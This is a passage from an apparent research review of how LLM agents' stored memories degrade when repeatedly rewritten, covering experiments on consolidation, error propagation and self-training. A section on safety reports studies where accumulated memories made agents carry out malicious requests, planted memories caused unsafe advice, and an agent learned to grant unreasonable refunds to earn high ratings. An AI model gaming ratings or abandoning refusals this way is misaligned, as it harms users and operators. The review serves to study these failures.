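Harnesses also have models rewrite what is already in memory, which can turn a correct note into a false lesson. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, D. Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by giving agents experience that was already correct. In their strictest tests, they gave the memory-writing model the right solutions, so failed attempts and wrong self-grades could not explain any decline in the agent's performance.

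### ARC-AGI Stream and the three schedules

The main testbed is ARC-AGI Stream, which imitates ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver infers from pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one into the other. Each ARC-AGI Stream puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "everything inside the hollow frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring. The agent sees ten worked examples and writes a Python function, which the harness runs on new grids.

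Between puzzles, a model can retain a puzzle and its solution as an episode, delete a memory entry, or consolidate episodes into a written strategy that describes when to use it and which steps to take. In the "auto" condition, the model chooses among these actions. In the "force" condition, it must consolidate at every round, and no episode is carried over to the next one.

The model can receive the same solutions on three schedules. It can read the whole pool and write the memory in one pass, or work through the pool one kind of puzzle at a time. On the third schedule, called streamed, it receives a few mixed puzzles at a time and revises its earlier notes. An agent that updates its memory after every job is closest to the streamed schedule.

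### Failing puzzles it had already solved

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. It solved 18 of them after consolidating their correct solutions in one pass, but only 10 after streamed consolidation. According to the paper's abstract, the model then failed 54% of the puzzles, but according to the appendix, it solved 54% and failed about 46%. The appendix must be right, since 10 out of 19 is 53%.

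One such run shows how this can happen. After ten passes over 19 puzzles of all six kinds, the memory held only one strategy, which was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, it wrote eight lines of code that were right on all ten test grids, but with the memory it looked for a frame, hollowed out the contents and failed on all ten.

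But the fall from 100% exaggerates the damage. D. Zhang and colleagues picked the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that sometimes succeeds by luck will do worse on a second try even if nothing else changes. They later ran the model ten times without memory and kept the 33 puzzles it solved in at least half of the runs. It averaged only 58.5% on these. In ten repeats of the 19-puzzle test, accuracy averaged 70.0% with batched updates and 55.8% with streamed ones. The update schedule clearly matters, but these figures don't show that streamed memory was worse than none.

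Running the stream for longer gives better evidence. On the 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1% after one epoch (one pass through the training puzzles) and 38.5% after ten. The difference between the first figure and the no-memory score could be due to chance, and the selection may have slightly inflated the no-memory score. The later drop of nearly 17 points has neither problem, because the agent had memory both times and the main difference was how often the model had rewritten it. After ten epochs, the agent failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs.

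The agent could apparently still work out many of the answers. When D. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA to improve the solver's prompt, accuracy with a ten-epoch memory rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt described stored strategies as tentative hints, which the solver should ignore if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

### Rise and decline on other tasks

The decline also appeared in ALFWorld's household chores. GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful attempts into ten general lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times, using six more successful attempts each time. Two small Qwen models each finished 15 of 48 test chores without memory and 35 with the memory from the 20th rewrite. After 200 rewrites, they finished 15 and 16. A larger Qwen model finished 19 chores without memory, 41 with the original ten lessons, which was its best result, and 22 after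 200 rewrites. Some of this loss may have occurred because a weaker model rewrote a stronger model's notes.

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-5.4-mini kept notes on 485 attempts, each with a report of how well it had gone. The agent's average test score was 7.45 after the first round of updates, −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth. (The benchmark gives negative scores for some failures.)

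D. Zhang and colleagues also ran seven published memory designs for 400 updates and measured how far each fell from its best score. On WebShop, the losses ranged from 6.4 to 21.1 points with GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0 to 7.6 with Claude Sonnet 5. On AppWorld, even ACE, which adds separate entries to prevent collapse, lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Sonnet. The small losses mean little, because this measure can never show an improvement and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a 50-point loss.

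Stronger models with full control of their memory were no better at keeping their gains. In the next test, each model ran in OpenCode, a coding agent, at its maximum reasoning setting, and could inspect, revise or delete anything it had stored. The scores are the percentage of 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
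| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models peaked early and ended lower. It is less clear whether their final memory was worse than having none. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ended five puzzles below their no-memory scores, GLM ended level, and Sonnet was still four puzzles ahead. In this testbed, GPT-5.4's scores typically varied by two or three puzzles between identical runs, so gaps of four or five are suggestive at best. The falls of 22 points from the peak are harder to attribute to chance.

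Long prompts can't explain the decline either. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### Which part of the update does the damage

A streamed update can lose information when the model first puts a solution into words. The model can also introduce errors because it sees its earlier notes or because it edits them. D. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do. Each update covered one puzzle, and the model had to consolidate every time.

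| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy at step 400 (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier entries (the usual method) | 43.2 |
| Add entries only, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but never edit them | 64.0 |
| Add entries only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Store the correct solutions, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

Accuracy was 38.6% without memory, so even the worst of these memories was not clearly harmful. Banning edits while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by about 21 points. When each update covered eight puzzles, the same ban raised accuracy from 47.8% to 66.0%. An agent that finds a bad entry may therefore do better to delete it than to reword it.

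When a model could only add new entries, hiding the earlier ones from it raised accuracy by 20 points. An early mistake had been shaping later notes, even though every new solution was correct and the agent had not acted on the mistake. A stored error can therefore spread through memory writing alone, without the cycle of action and false confirmation in the flaky-test example. But seeing old notes also helps a model decide where new material belongs. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the entries gave no benefit, and the store filled with so many duplicates that it outgrew the context window.

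Fewer, larger updates reduced the damage. With forced consolidation, accuracy at step 400 was 43.2% when the model processed one puzzle at a time and 59.0% when it processed 32 at a time. The larger batches gave it more chance to identify which puzzles shared a rule, but accuracy was still well below the 76.6% from keeping the solutions.

### How a correct solution becomes a bad lesson

Many of the bad entries combined experiences that didn't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 received the correct code for a puzzle that keeps only the objects inside a frame. In the strategy it wrote, it added steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and marking the centre of the inner object with that shape's colour. No kind of puzzle in the set works this way, and the extra steps resemble parts of two other kinds. The model could tell the six kinds apart, since it eventually stored examples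 of each when it could keep episodes as they were. But this took 71 updates and 568 puzzles, and forced consolidation made it merge them long before that.

Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. Early in the ALFWorld run, the memory contained advice to use a desk lamp for chores that require examining something in the light. After 200 rewrites, 21 of its 38 entries included advice to always light targets with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test chores needed one. These entries had displaced a useful distinction between heating and cooling.

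ExpeL's voting system hid a similar loss. Its top rule began as specific advice on chores of the form "examine X with Y". Successive edits turned it into a recommendation to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent would do anyway. By then it had 99 votes, because each edit added a vote and kept the votes for the earlier wording.

When the puzzles all came from one family, the memory had the opposite problem. It kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One strategy for framed objects, from a more varied run, suggests how a lesson can narrow. Its main recipe survived, but each revision kept the latest variation and lost an earlier one. The first version included instructions for mirroring the objects inside the frame. A later version replaced these with instructions for recolouring, and the last replaced recolouring with shifting.

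D. Zhang and colleagues measured the harm from one bad memory entry by deleting it. A model had turned 128 perfect WebShop purchases into eight workflows, the last of which advised paging through the search results until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to stop. With that workflow deleted, perfect purchases in 50 sessions rose from 7 to 14 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini, and both models turned fewer than half as many pages. Each figure comes from a single run, but deleting the entry tests whether it caused the failures, which reading a log can't do. The model wrote the workflows in one pass over the purchases, so a bad abstraction can arise without hundreds of rewrites.

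### The case for keeping the original record

If consolidation loses so much, an agent might do better to skip it. On ARC-AGI Stream, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with the correct code for past puzzles in its context and 70.4% with plain-language descriptions, and neither score declined over the stream. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of chores without memory, 91% with the full collection of past attempts, 75% with ACE, and 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

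Those ALFWorld attempts were not quite raw, because a model had summarised each one separately and included guidelines in the summaries. The comparison therefore favours writing one account per attempt and not rewriting it, but it does not show that abstraction is useless. Past attempts also help most when tasks are similar, as they are in both of these testbeds. On the more varied tasks of Gaia2, Allard and colleagues found that written guidelines improved performance but raw trajectories did not.

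When GPT-5.4 could choose whether to consolidate its memory, it mostly kept episodes and wrote few strategies. D. Zhang and colleagues report that agents with this choice had about twice the accuracy of those that had to consolidate, and that removing all the written strategies made little difference. With only the strategies, the agent did no better than without memory.

Their ten-run averages for the two conditions don't show the same advantage. At step 400, with 1, 8 and 32 puzzles per update, agents with the choice scored 49.0%, 39.8% and 55.4%, against 43.2%, 47.8% and 59.0% for forced consolidation. The results probably differ because the benefit depends on the solver reading the stored episodes, and permission to skip a rewrite adds little by itself.

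*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) independently supports keeping simple records. In this benchmark, similar puzzles return after a gap with new grids. The benchmark penalizes wrong answers and the use of worked examples, so useful memory lowers an agent's penalty. Storing each puzzle's examples and replaying them cut GLM-5.3 Flash's penalty on returning puzzles by 44%. Having the agent write its own notes cut the penalty by 12%, which may have been chance. The reduction was 74% once the agent had expert instructions to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle. Neither the stored examples nor the notes measurably reduced the penalty on puzzles the agent had never seen.

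### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

Unlike catastrophic forgetting, this decline involved no change to the model's weights, and it occurred even when the model kept revisiting the same puzzles. Replay protects networks by mixing tasks, but mixing kinds of puzzle within an update made these memories worse. Besides losing correct strategies, the memory stores gained false ones, including rules that no puzzle had ever followed.

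D. Zhang and colleagues also cite the gap between streamed and one-pass updates as evidence that the two problems are distinct. This argument is weaker, because a network trained on tasks one after another also does worse than one trained on all of them together. Their results also show some plain interference between tasks. In ScienceWorld, a memory carried through 15 kinds of task collected about five times as many overgeneralised entries as memories written afresh for each kind, according to a model that judged the entries. Keeping the original episodes for later use also resembles replay.

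### Damage from rewriting and damage from bad experience

Bad rewriting had harmed D. Zhang's agents even though their evidence was correct. Within weeks, *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested the reverse case, in which the experience is biased and the consolidation is perfect. The bias still passed into later behaviour, and the effect was detectable when only 20% of the memories were biased. Asking a model to rewrite the biased memories in neutral terms did not return the agent's behaviour to what it was with unbiased memories, so better rewriting can't make up for bad evidence.

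The two kinds of damage can also combine. In one ARC-AGI Stream run, GPT-5.4 could see failed attempts, clearly labelled as failures, along with their wrong outputs, to help it weed out bad strategies. By the end, two of its five strategies described an invented rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. D. Zhang and colleagues traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed attempts, so the model had turned a mistake into a recommendation even though the feedback was correct.

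Rewriting can distort facts about people as well as procedures. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked memories through repeated extraction and consolidation and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. On questions that depended on the affected memory, distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model, while removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. A distorted memory was nearly as harmful as a missing one, and it gives an agent less reason to suspect a problem.

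### Consolidation that keeps more of the evidence

Some designs limit what a rewrite can remove. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes a system in which a model merges two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other. Ordinary checks ensure that every lesson is still accounted for. On AppWorld, using the benchmark's result for each attempt, the system turned 290 lessons from DeepSeek-V3.2 into 191 guidelines and raised that model's task completion from 79.8% to 89.3%. An earlier version, which asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, produced twelve that read well but added only 2.9 points. Most of the gain it missed came from the 144 guidelines that were each based on a single lesson.

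Not every model did better with more guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but to 55.4% with a selection of about 29. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points from a compressed set of twelve, and Jayaram and colleagues didn't test it with any other kind of set. They treat differences of less than about five tasks, or three points, as noise.

A system that preserves every lesson also preserves the false ones. One guideline, which many attempts had independently produced, was to keep requesting pages of results until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and failed a task it had passed without memory. The IBM team corrected the guideline by hand. A lesson can be wrong even if a model drew it from many attempts, and Jayaram and colleagues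 would not run such a system unattended without a signal of correctness or age. They also consolidated only once, so their results don't show how the guidelines would hold up after hundreds of updates.

When a system does update its memory repeatedly, links to the original attempts help. *SKILL-KD* (2026) gives the consolidating model a log of past edits and access to the trajectories behind each rule, so that it could check earlier cases before overwriting a rule. Without the log and trajectories, a skill for spreadsheet tasks had grown to 50 rules, some of which were fixes for particular cells. *Use and Disuse* (2026) lets the account of what happened become less detailed with each rewrite but forbids shortening the knowledge drawn from it. Wang and colleagues go further and discard each abstraction after use. Anthropic's "dreams" leave both the old store and the transcripts intact, so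 a bad rewrite can at least be reversed.

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that consolidates an agent's memory. After each session, a writer adds notes without changing the old ones. Every few sessions, a separate model takes the new notes and any old ones the agent has recently used, reads the trajectories behind them where needed, and writes a smaller set to replace them. Reinforcement learning rewards this model when an agent with the new set does well on other tasks, and when removing entries at random makes the agent do worse. The second reward discourages duplicates and harmful advice. The training signal is therefore external, even though the notes are the agent's own.

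The trained consolidator reached 41.1% success on ScienceWorld, seven points above the best alternative, with a memory one-twelfth the size. It also led on ALFWorld and WebArena without further training. Ye and colleagues replace old entries, much like the operation that did so much damage on ARC-AGI Stream, so their results suggest that a model can learn to do this well. However, a success rate for a whole stream of tasks can hide a decline towards its end. Comparing the memory with a plain store of the same trajectories, at regular intervals over several hundred sessions, would show whether training has removed the decline or only postponed it.

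## Experiments on reusing stored experience

Agents rewrite their memories and also act on them, and the results become new memories. Researchers have mostly tested this cycle by grading results with feedback from the environment or known correct answers, so self-grading can't explain most of the errors that persisted.

### Copying similar cases, mistakes included

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents a store of past tasks and what an agent had done on each. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the harness retrieved one to four similar cases and showed them to the model, usually GPT-4o-mini, as examples.

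Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. It is also based on running averages, which can rise together just because the store is filling up.

A further experiment with AgentDriver gives better evidence that errors in stored paths make new paths worse. The harness retrieved the same cases as before but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that an LLM judge approved, it fell further behind the comparison agent over the run. This was partly because the comparison agent had more and more correct cases to draw on, but storing everything also left the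 agent's own success rate flat or falling. When the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, it caught up within about 2,000 tasks.

### What selection and deletion changed

Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for what the agent should keep.

| Rule for the store | EHRAgent (%) | AgentDriver (%) | CIC-IoT Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting cases, add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
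| Add every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what an LLM judge accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete cases with poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add what agrees with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete cases with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The paper calls the filter in the last two rows human evaluation, but a program compared each attempt with the correct answer. Human reviewers would miss some errors, so they would probably help less.

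The LLM judge had mixed results. For EHRAgent, the judgment was only the agent's own signal that it had finished, yet accuracy nearly doubled compared with adding nothing to the store. The agent solved about 750 of 2,392 tasks in that run and stored nearly 1,800 attempts, so more than half of the stored attempts must have been wrong. The filter probably helped by keeping out attempts that the agent never completed. For AgentDriver, the judge read each planned path without seeing the correct one, and the agent performed worse than if it had added nothing.

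The deletion rule removed a case after about five retrievals if the tasks it had guided had gone badly on average. This is close to the score that Sarukkai and colleagues used to find harmful examples, and it depends just as much on reliable judgments of whether tasks succeeded. When tasks were judged against correct answers, the rule improved all three agents. When an LLM judged them, the rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's performance by more than seven points, leaving it well below the agent that had added no cases. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm both by letting bad cases into memory and by causing good ones to be deleted.

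### How a deleted rule can return

Deleting a false rule may not eliminate the error if the agent keeps a record of what it did under that rule. Wang and colleagues call it propagation when an agent retrieves a stored error and acts on it, and reproduction when the resulting trajectory leads a model to infer the same error again. Both can occur in the flaky-test example.

1. On Monday, the shop agent stores the rule "rerun the payment test until it passes".
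2. On Friday, the harness loads the rule. The test fails, the agent reruns it, and it passes. The error has propagated. The harness stores the log of the session and marks it as a success.
3. The shop's owner notices the rule and deletes it, but leaves the log.
4. A week later, the harness gives the model several successful logs and asks for reusable lessons. In Friday's log, a rerun came just before success, so the model writes "If a payment test fails, run it again before investigating". The error has been reproduced.
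5. The next session follows the new rule and leaves another log like Friday's.

No step requires the agent to grade itself, because the verdict comes from the test.

### Keeping the record and discarding the advice

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the harness retrieves past attempts at similar tasks. It may show them to the agent unchanged or have the model write temporary guidance from them. This guidance can be a pattern of actions or a plan based on successes, or warnings based on failures. After the task, the harness saves the new trajectory and discards the guidance.

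To choose among these four options, the harness usually gives each one a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past attempts that the harness looks up, at most ten, and n is how many of them used the option. Each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra model call. The average gives more weight to similar and recent attempts. The second term is a bonus that is larger for options with fewer trials. With ten past attempts, an option tried twice gets a bonus of 0.54, compared with 0.38 for one tried four times. The bonus reduces the risk of abandoning a good option after early bad luck, which is known as the hot stove effect.

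In an invented example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The harness finds three failures at similar chores, in which an agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The model turns these into three warnings, and the agent finishes the chore in six steps.

Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open-weight models. In each of ten rounds, the agent learned from 50 training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The environment determined every outcome. The table gives the success rate after the last round, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

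| What the agent kept | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct, a plain agent loop) | 40.6 |
| Abstractions | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3 |
| Trajectories | 53.5 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9 |

*More Memory, Worse Agents* found that agents with stored abstractions beat the memoryless agent in all nine combinations. Its title fits a narrower result, that adding abstractions to stored trajectories lowered average success from 53.5% to 49.3%. The effect depended on the model. Adding abstractions lowered average success from 35.6% to 25.3% with Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models, but raised it from 65.2% to 67.6% with Gemma-4-31B, the strongest.

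The most direct test of storing abstractions compared two versions of the agent that used the same kind of guidance, one discarding it after each task and the other keeping it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discard (%) | Keep (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
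| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |

Discarding old guidance worked better each time, although the test did not include Gemma, the only model that had benefited from storing both guidance and trajectories. The reason is less clear. Old guidance may contain errors, but it also fits the current task less closely than new guidance and takes up context that trajectories could have used.

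On ScienceWorld, Llama made only 1.15 model calls per task with both kinds of memory, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone. The agent was probably giving up almost at once, so some of the harm may have had little to do with false lessons spreading.

### The evidence for reproduction

Wang and colleagues checked whether harmful abstractions lead to more harmful abstractions. They recorded which stored abstractions were in the agent's context during each attempt and which new ones the model drew from that attempt. They flagged an abstraction as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often with it than without it. In most of the six settings, new abstractions were more likely to be flagged if a flagged abstraction had been in context during the attempt they came from. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

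This would happen if errors passed from one lesson to the next, but also if some tasks were harder than others. An agent mostly retrieves advice about a hard kind of chore when it faces that chore, and it often fails, so even correct advice can look harmful. The next lesson drawn from those attempts is about the same kind of chore, so it can look harmful for the same reason.

The flags are also unreliable for abstractions that agents rarely used, since three test episodes were enough to judge one. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time and a rule makes no difference. If they retrieve the rule three times, they will fail at least once about half the time, and one failure is enough to flag the rule. The paper gives no group sizes for these comparisons and acknowledges that nobody rechecked the totals against the underlying logs.

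Two smaller experiments controlled what was in memory. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved about seven without any stored skills, twelve with correct ones and six with deliberately wrong ones. The correct skills helped far more than the wrong ones hurt, though a difference of one task is too small to show much about the harm. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new skills before storage raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the Anti-Persistence agent was given the screened skills as a permanent addition, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. That addition never changed, so new false rules can't have built up in it, and stored advice can evidently do harm for other reasons.

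As with the notes about the tomato, a direct test would remove the false rule and see whether it came back. Here, the test would compare logs from agents that had followed the rule with logs from agents that had not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Anti-Persistence could still reproduce a false rule, because it keeps the trajectories. In the shop, the model could infer the same bad advice from Friday's log before every task, even though the harness discarded the advice each time.

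### Do agents follow the lessons they store?

A rule can be reproduced through behaviour only if it affects behaviour. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored experience affects what agents do by altering what they retrieved. They shuffled the steps of past trajectories or substituted unrelated trajectories. They also garbled written lessons or replaced them with irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols.

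Tampering with trajectories usually lowered performance sharply, while tampering with lessons usually made little difference. ReasoningBank gives the agent only written lessons. Removing the lessons section lowered success on WebArena, but the agent did about as well with garbled lessons or meaningless symbols as with the real lessons. Some of ReasoningBank's reported gain may therefore come from having a block of text in the prompt, whatever it contains. The pattern also held for newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

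These results make it less likely that written rules generally explain why agents repeat their errors, but average success rates can't rule it out. In *Lessons from Luck*, some models did follow their own misleading lessons.

### When records mislead more than lessons

Trajectories worked better than abstractions in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where training and test tasks came from the same benchmark. Abstractions can work better when the tasks are less similar. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of coding work. General insights helped most and trajectories least, although both were better than no memory. *REM* (2026) cites research by Hu and colleagues in which detailed trajectories lowered performance, mainly on hard tasks. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), abstract insights did not have this effect.

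Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *STRATA* how a detailed record can mislead an agent. Instructions for heating tin until it melts closely resemble instructions for cooling tin until it solidifies, so a similarity search may retrieve the wrong ones, which the agent may then follow step by step. When their own memory system linked such opposites and warned the agent not to confuse them, the agent's ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7. An agent without memory scored 80.6. There were only 23 ScienceWorld tasks, but success on ALFWorld's 134 chores also rose, from 89.5% to 98.6%.

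Zhu and colleagues compared memory designs, giving every system the environment's evaluation of each task attempt. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, outperformed a plain store of episode summaries on every benchmark. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, it scored 94.6%, compared with 88.2% for the summaries. Hermes, an open-source agent that stores concrete procedures, completed 35.8% of the standard AppWorld tasks, while an agent with no memory completed 66.9%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to harmful copying, but other parts of Hermes may have contributed, since it is a complete agent framework.

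### Safety behaviour as memory accumulates

Useful experience can also change how an agent responds to harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through software bugs for three rounds and write down successful strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered the share it carried out to 13.1%.

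They also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing had worked well, and the agent gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Across 40 such cases, the models made unsafe choices 71.8% of the time on average, and made none without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows how agents respond to misleading experience but not how often they would accumulate it themselves.

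A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations comes closer to that question. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers suddenly rose. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This explanation comes from reading the log of a single run, with ten test questions at each check. If it is right, the error would reinforce itself through external feedback, because the simulated customer really was pleased and each further refund would produce more evidence for the same policy. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports similar drift in agents that repeatedly received high rewards for breaking their constraints.

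Agents can also repeat mistakes by reusing stored tools. Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then gave them a similar job in which the archive might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second jobs ended unsafely. Without a comparison to agents that wrote new code for the second job, it is unclear how many of these unsafe outcomes were due to reuse.

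In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks. With that experience, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. The researchers also controlled for prompt length, which the coding experiment did not. On one test of web agents, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful requests rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but only to 38% with equally long extra instructions instead. The increase was therefore due to the content of the memories rather than the longer prompt.

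Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to experience that shows agents how to finish tasks but never when to decline them. In the household test, though, 18 to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so mainly because the stored examples helped the agent format its actions correctly. Some agents had apparently been safe only because they couldn't complete the harmful task.

The harmful behaviour rose quickly and then mostly levelled off, although safety declined further in a run of 800 steps. The agents stored no experience from the harmful requests in these tests, so the rise was a side effect of learning useful things, not a self-reinforcing error. It may have levelled off because the harness always retrieved three memories, however many it had stored. When the researchers also stored experience from harmful tasks, records of completed tasks made behaviour steadily less safe. Records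 of refusals prevented much of the decline but also lowered success on harmless tasks.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested whether misleading memories planted in an agent's store do more harm as the agent adds its own answers. They asked three related questions in turn and saved each answer. Most of the harm was already present at the first question. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the first questions and, without feedback, the same share of the third. When a simulated user praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, the figure for the third question rose to 83.1%. In tasks that used tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 75.9% to 84.3% without feedback and from 73.5% to 94.0% with it. The questions differed between rounds, which may explain some of the change, but biased feedback usually made the increase larger.

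Without biased feedback, a safety instruction combined with a tool for correcting memories cut Qwen3-235B's unsafe answers to 20.4% on the first question and 16.7% on the third. The combination helped much less in the tool-using tasks, where 70% of the model's third-round responses were still unsafe.

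## Experiments that put self-generated lessons into the model's weights

The agents described so far store their lessons as text or code, which a person can read and delete. An agent can also learn through changes to its weights, made by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on material from past sessions. Often this training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

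Suppose the shop trains its agent on logs of sessions in which the payment test eventually passed. The agent becomes more inclined to rerun failing tests, perhaps in other projects too. There is no note to read or delete, so the owner may notice the habit only by watching how the agent handles failures. Restoring an older copy of the weights would remove the habit, but also everything useful the agent had learned since. Further training on counterexamples might weaken the habit, but could also disturb other behavior. *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a design between written notes and changes to the weights. It compresses past trajectories into trained prompts, which consist of numbers rather than readable words.

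The experiments below measure gains, forgetting and collapse. None of them tests whether a single false lesson can be found and removed, so the claim that this is harder in weights than in notes is an inference from how each stores lessons.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a method called SEAL, which has one training loop inside another.

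1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit.
2. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on this material.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the harness compares the answers with reference answers.
4. After trying five self-edits for each passage, the outer loop trains the model to write more like the one that helped most.

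The model, Qwen2.5-7B, went through two rounds of the outer loop, each with 50 passages. The table shows its accuracy on questions about new passages, learned either one at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage (%) | 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
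| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With 200 passages, 8.3 of the 11.1 points gained came from training on the model's own statements before anyone had graded a self-edit. Self-generated training data can therefore help without feedback, at least when the model derives it from a reliable text. If the shop agent derived statements from its note about the flaky test, it would train on several versions of the same mistake.

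The outer loop's feedback was external, because the questions came with reference answers. But it rewarded only what helped answer those questions, so a false statement about something else could go undetected. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could eventually write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for reference answers, but a model that misread the passage might then write both a false statement and a question that confirms it.

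In a second test, a small Llama model chose how to vary the examples in an ARC puzzle and how to train on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with suitable training.

To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on them fell gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because every test involves training and questioning a separate version of the model.

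### Self-distillation: learning from a better-informed copy

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The aim is to minimise

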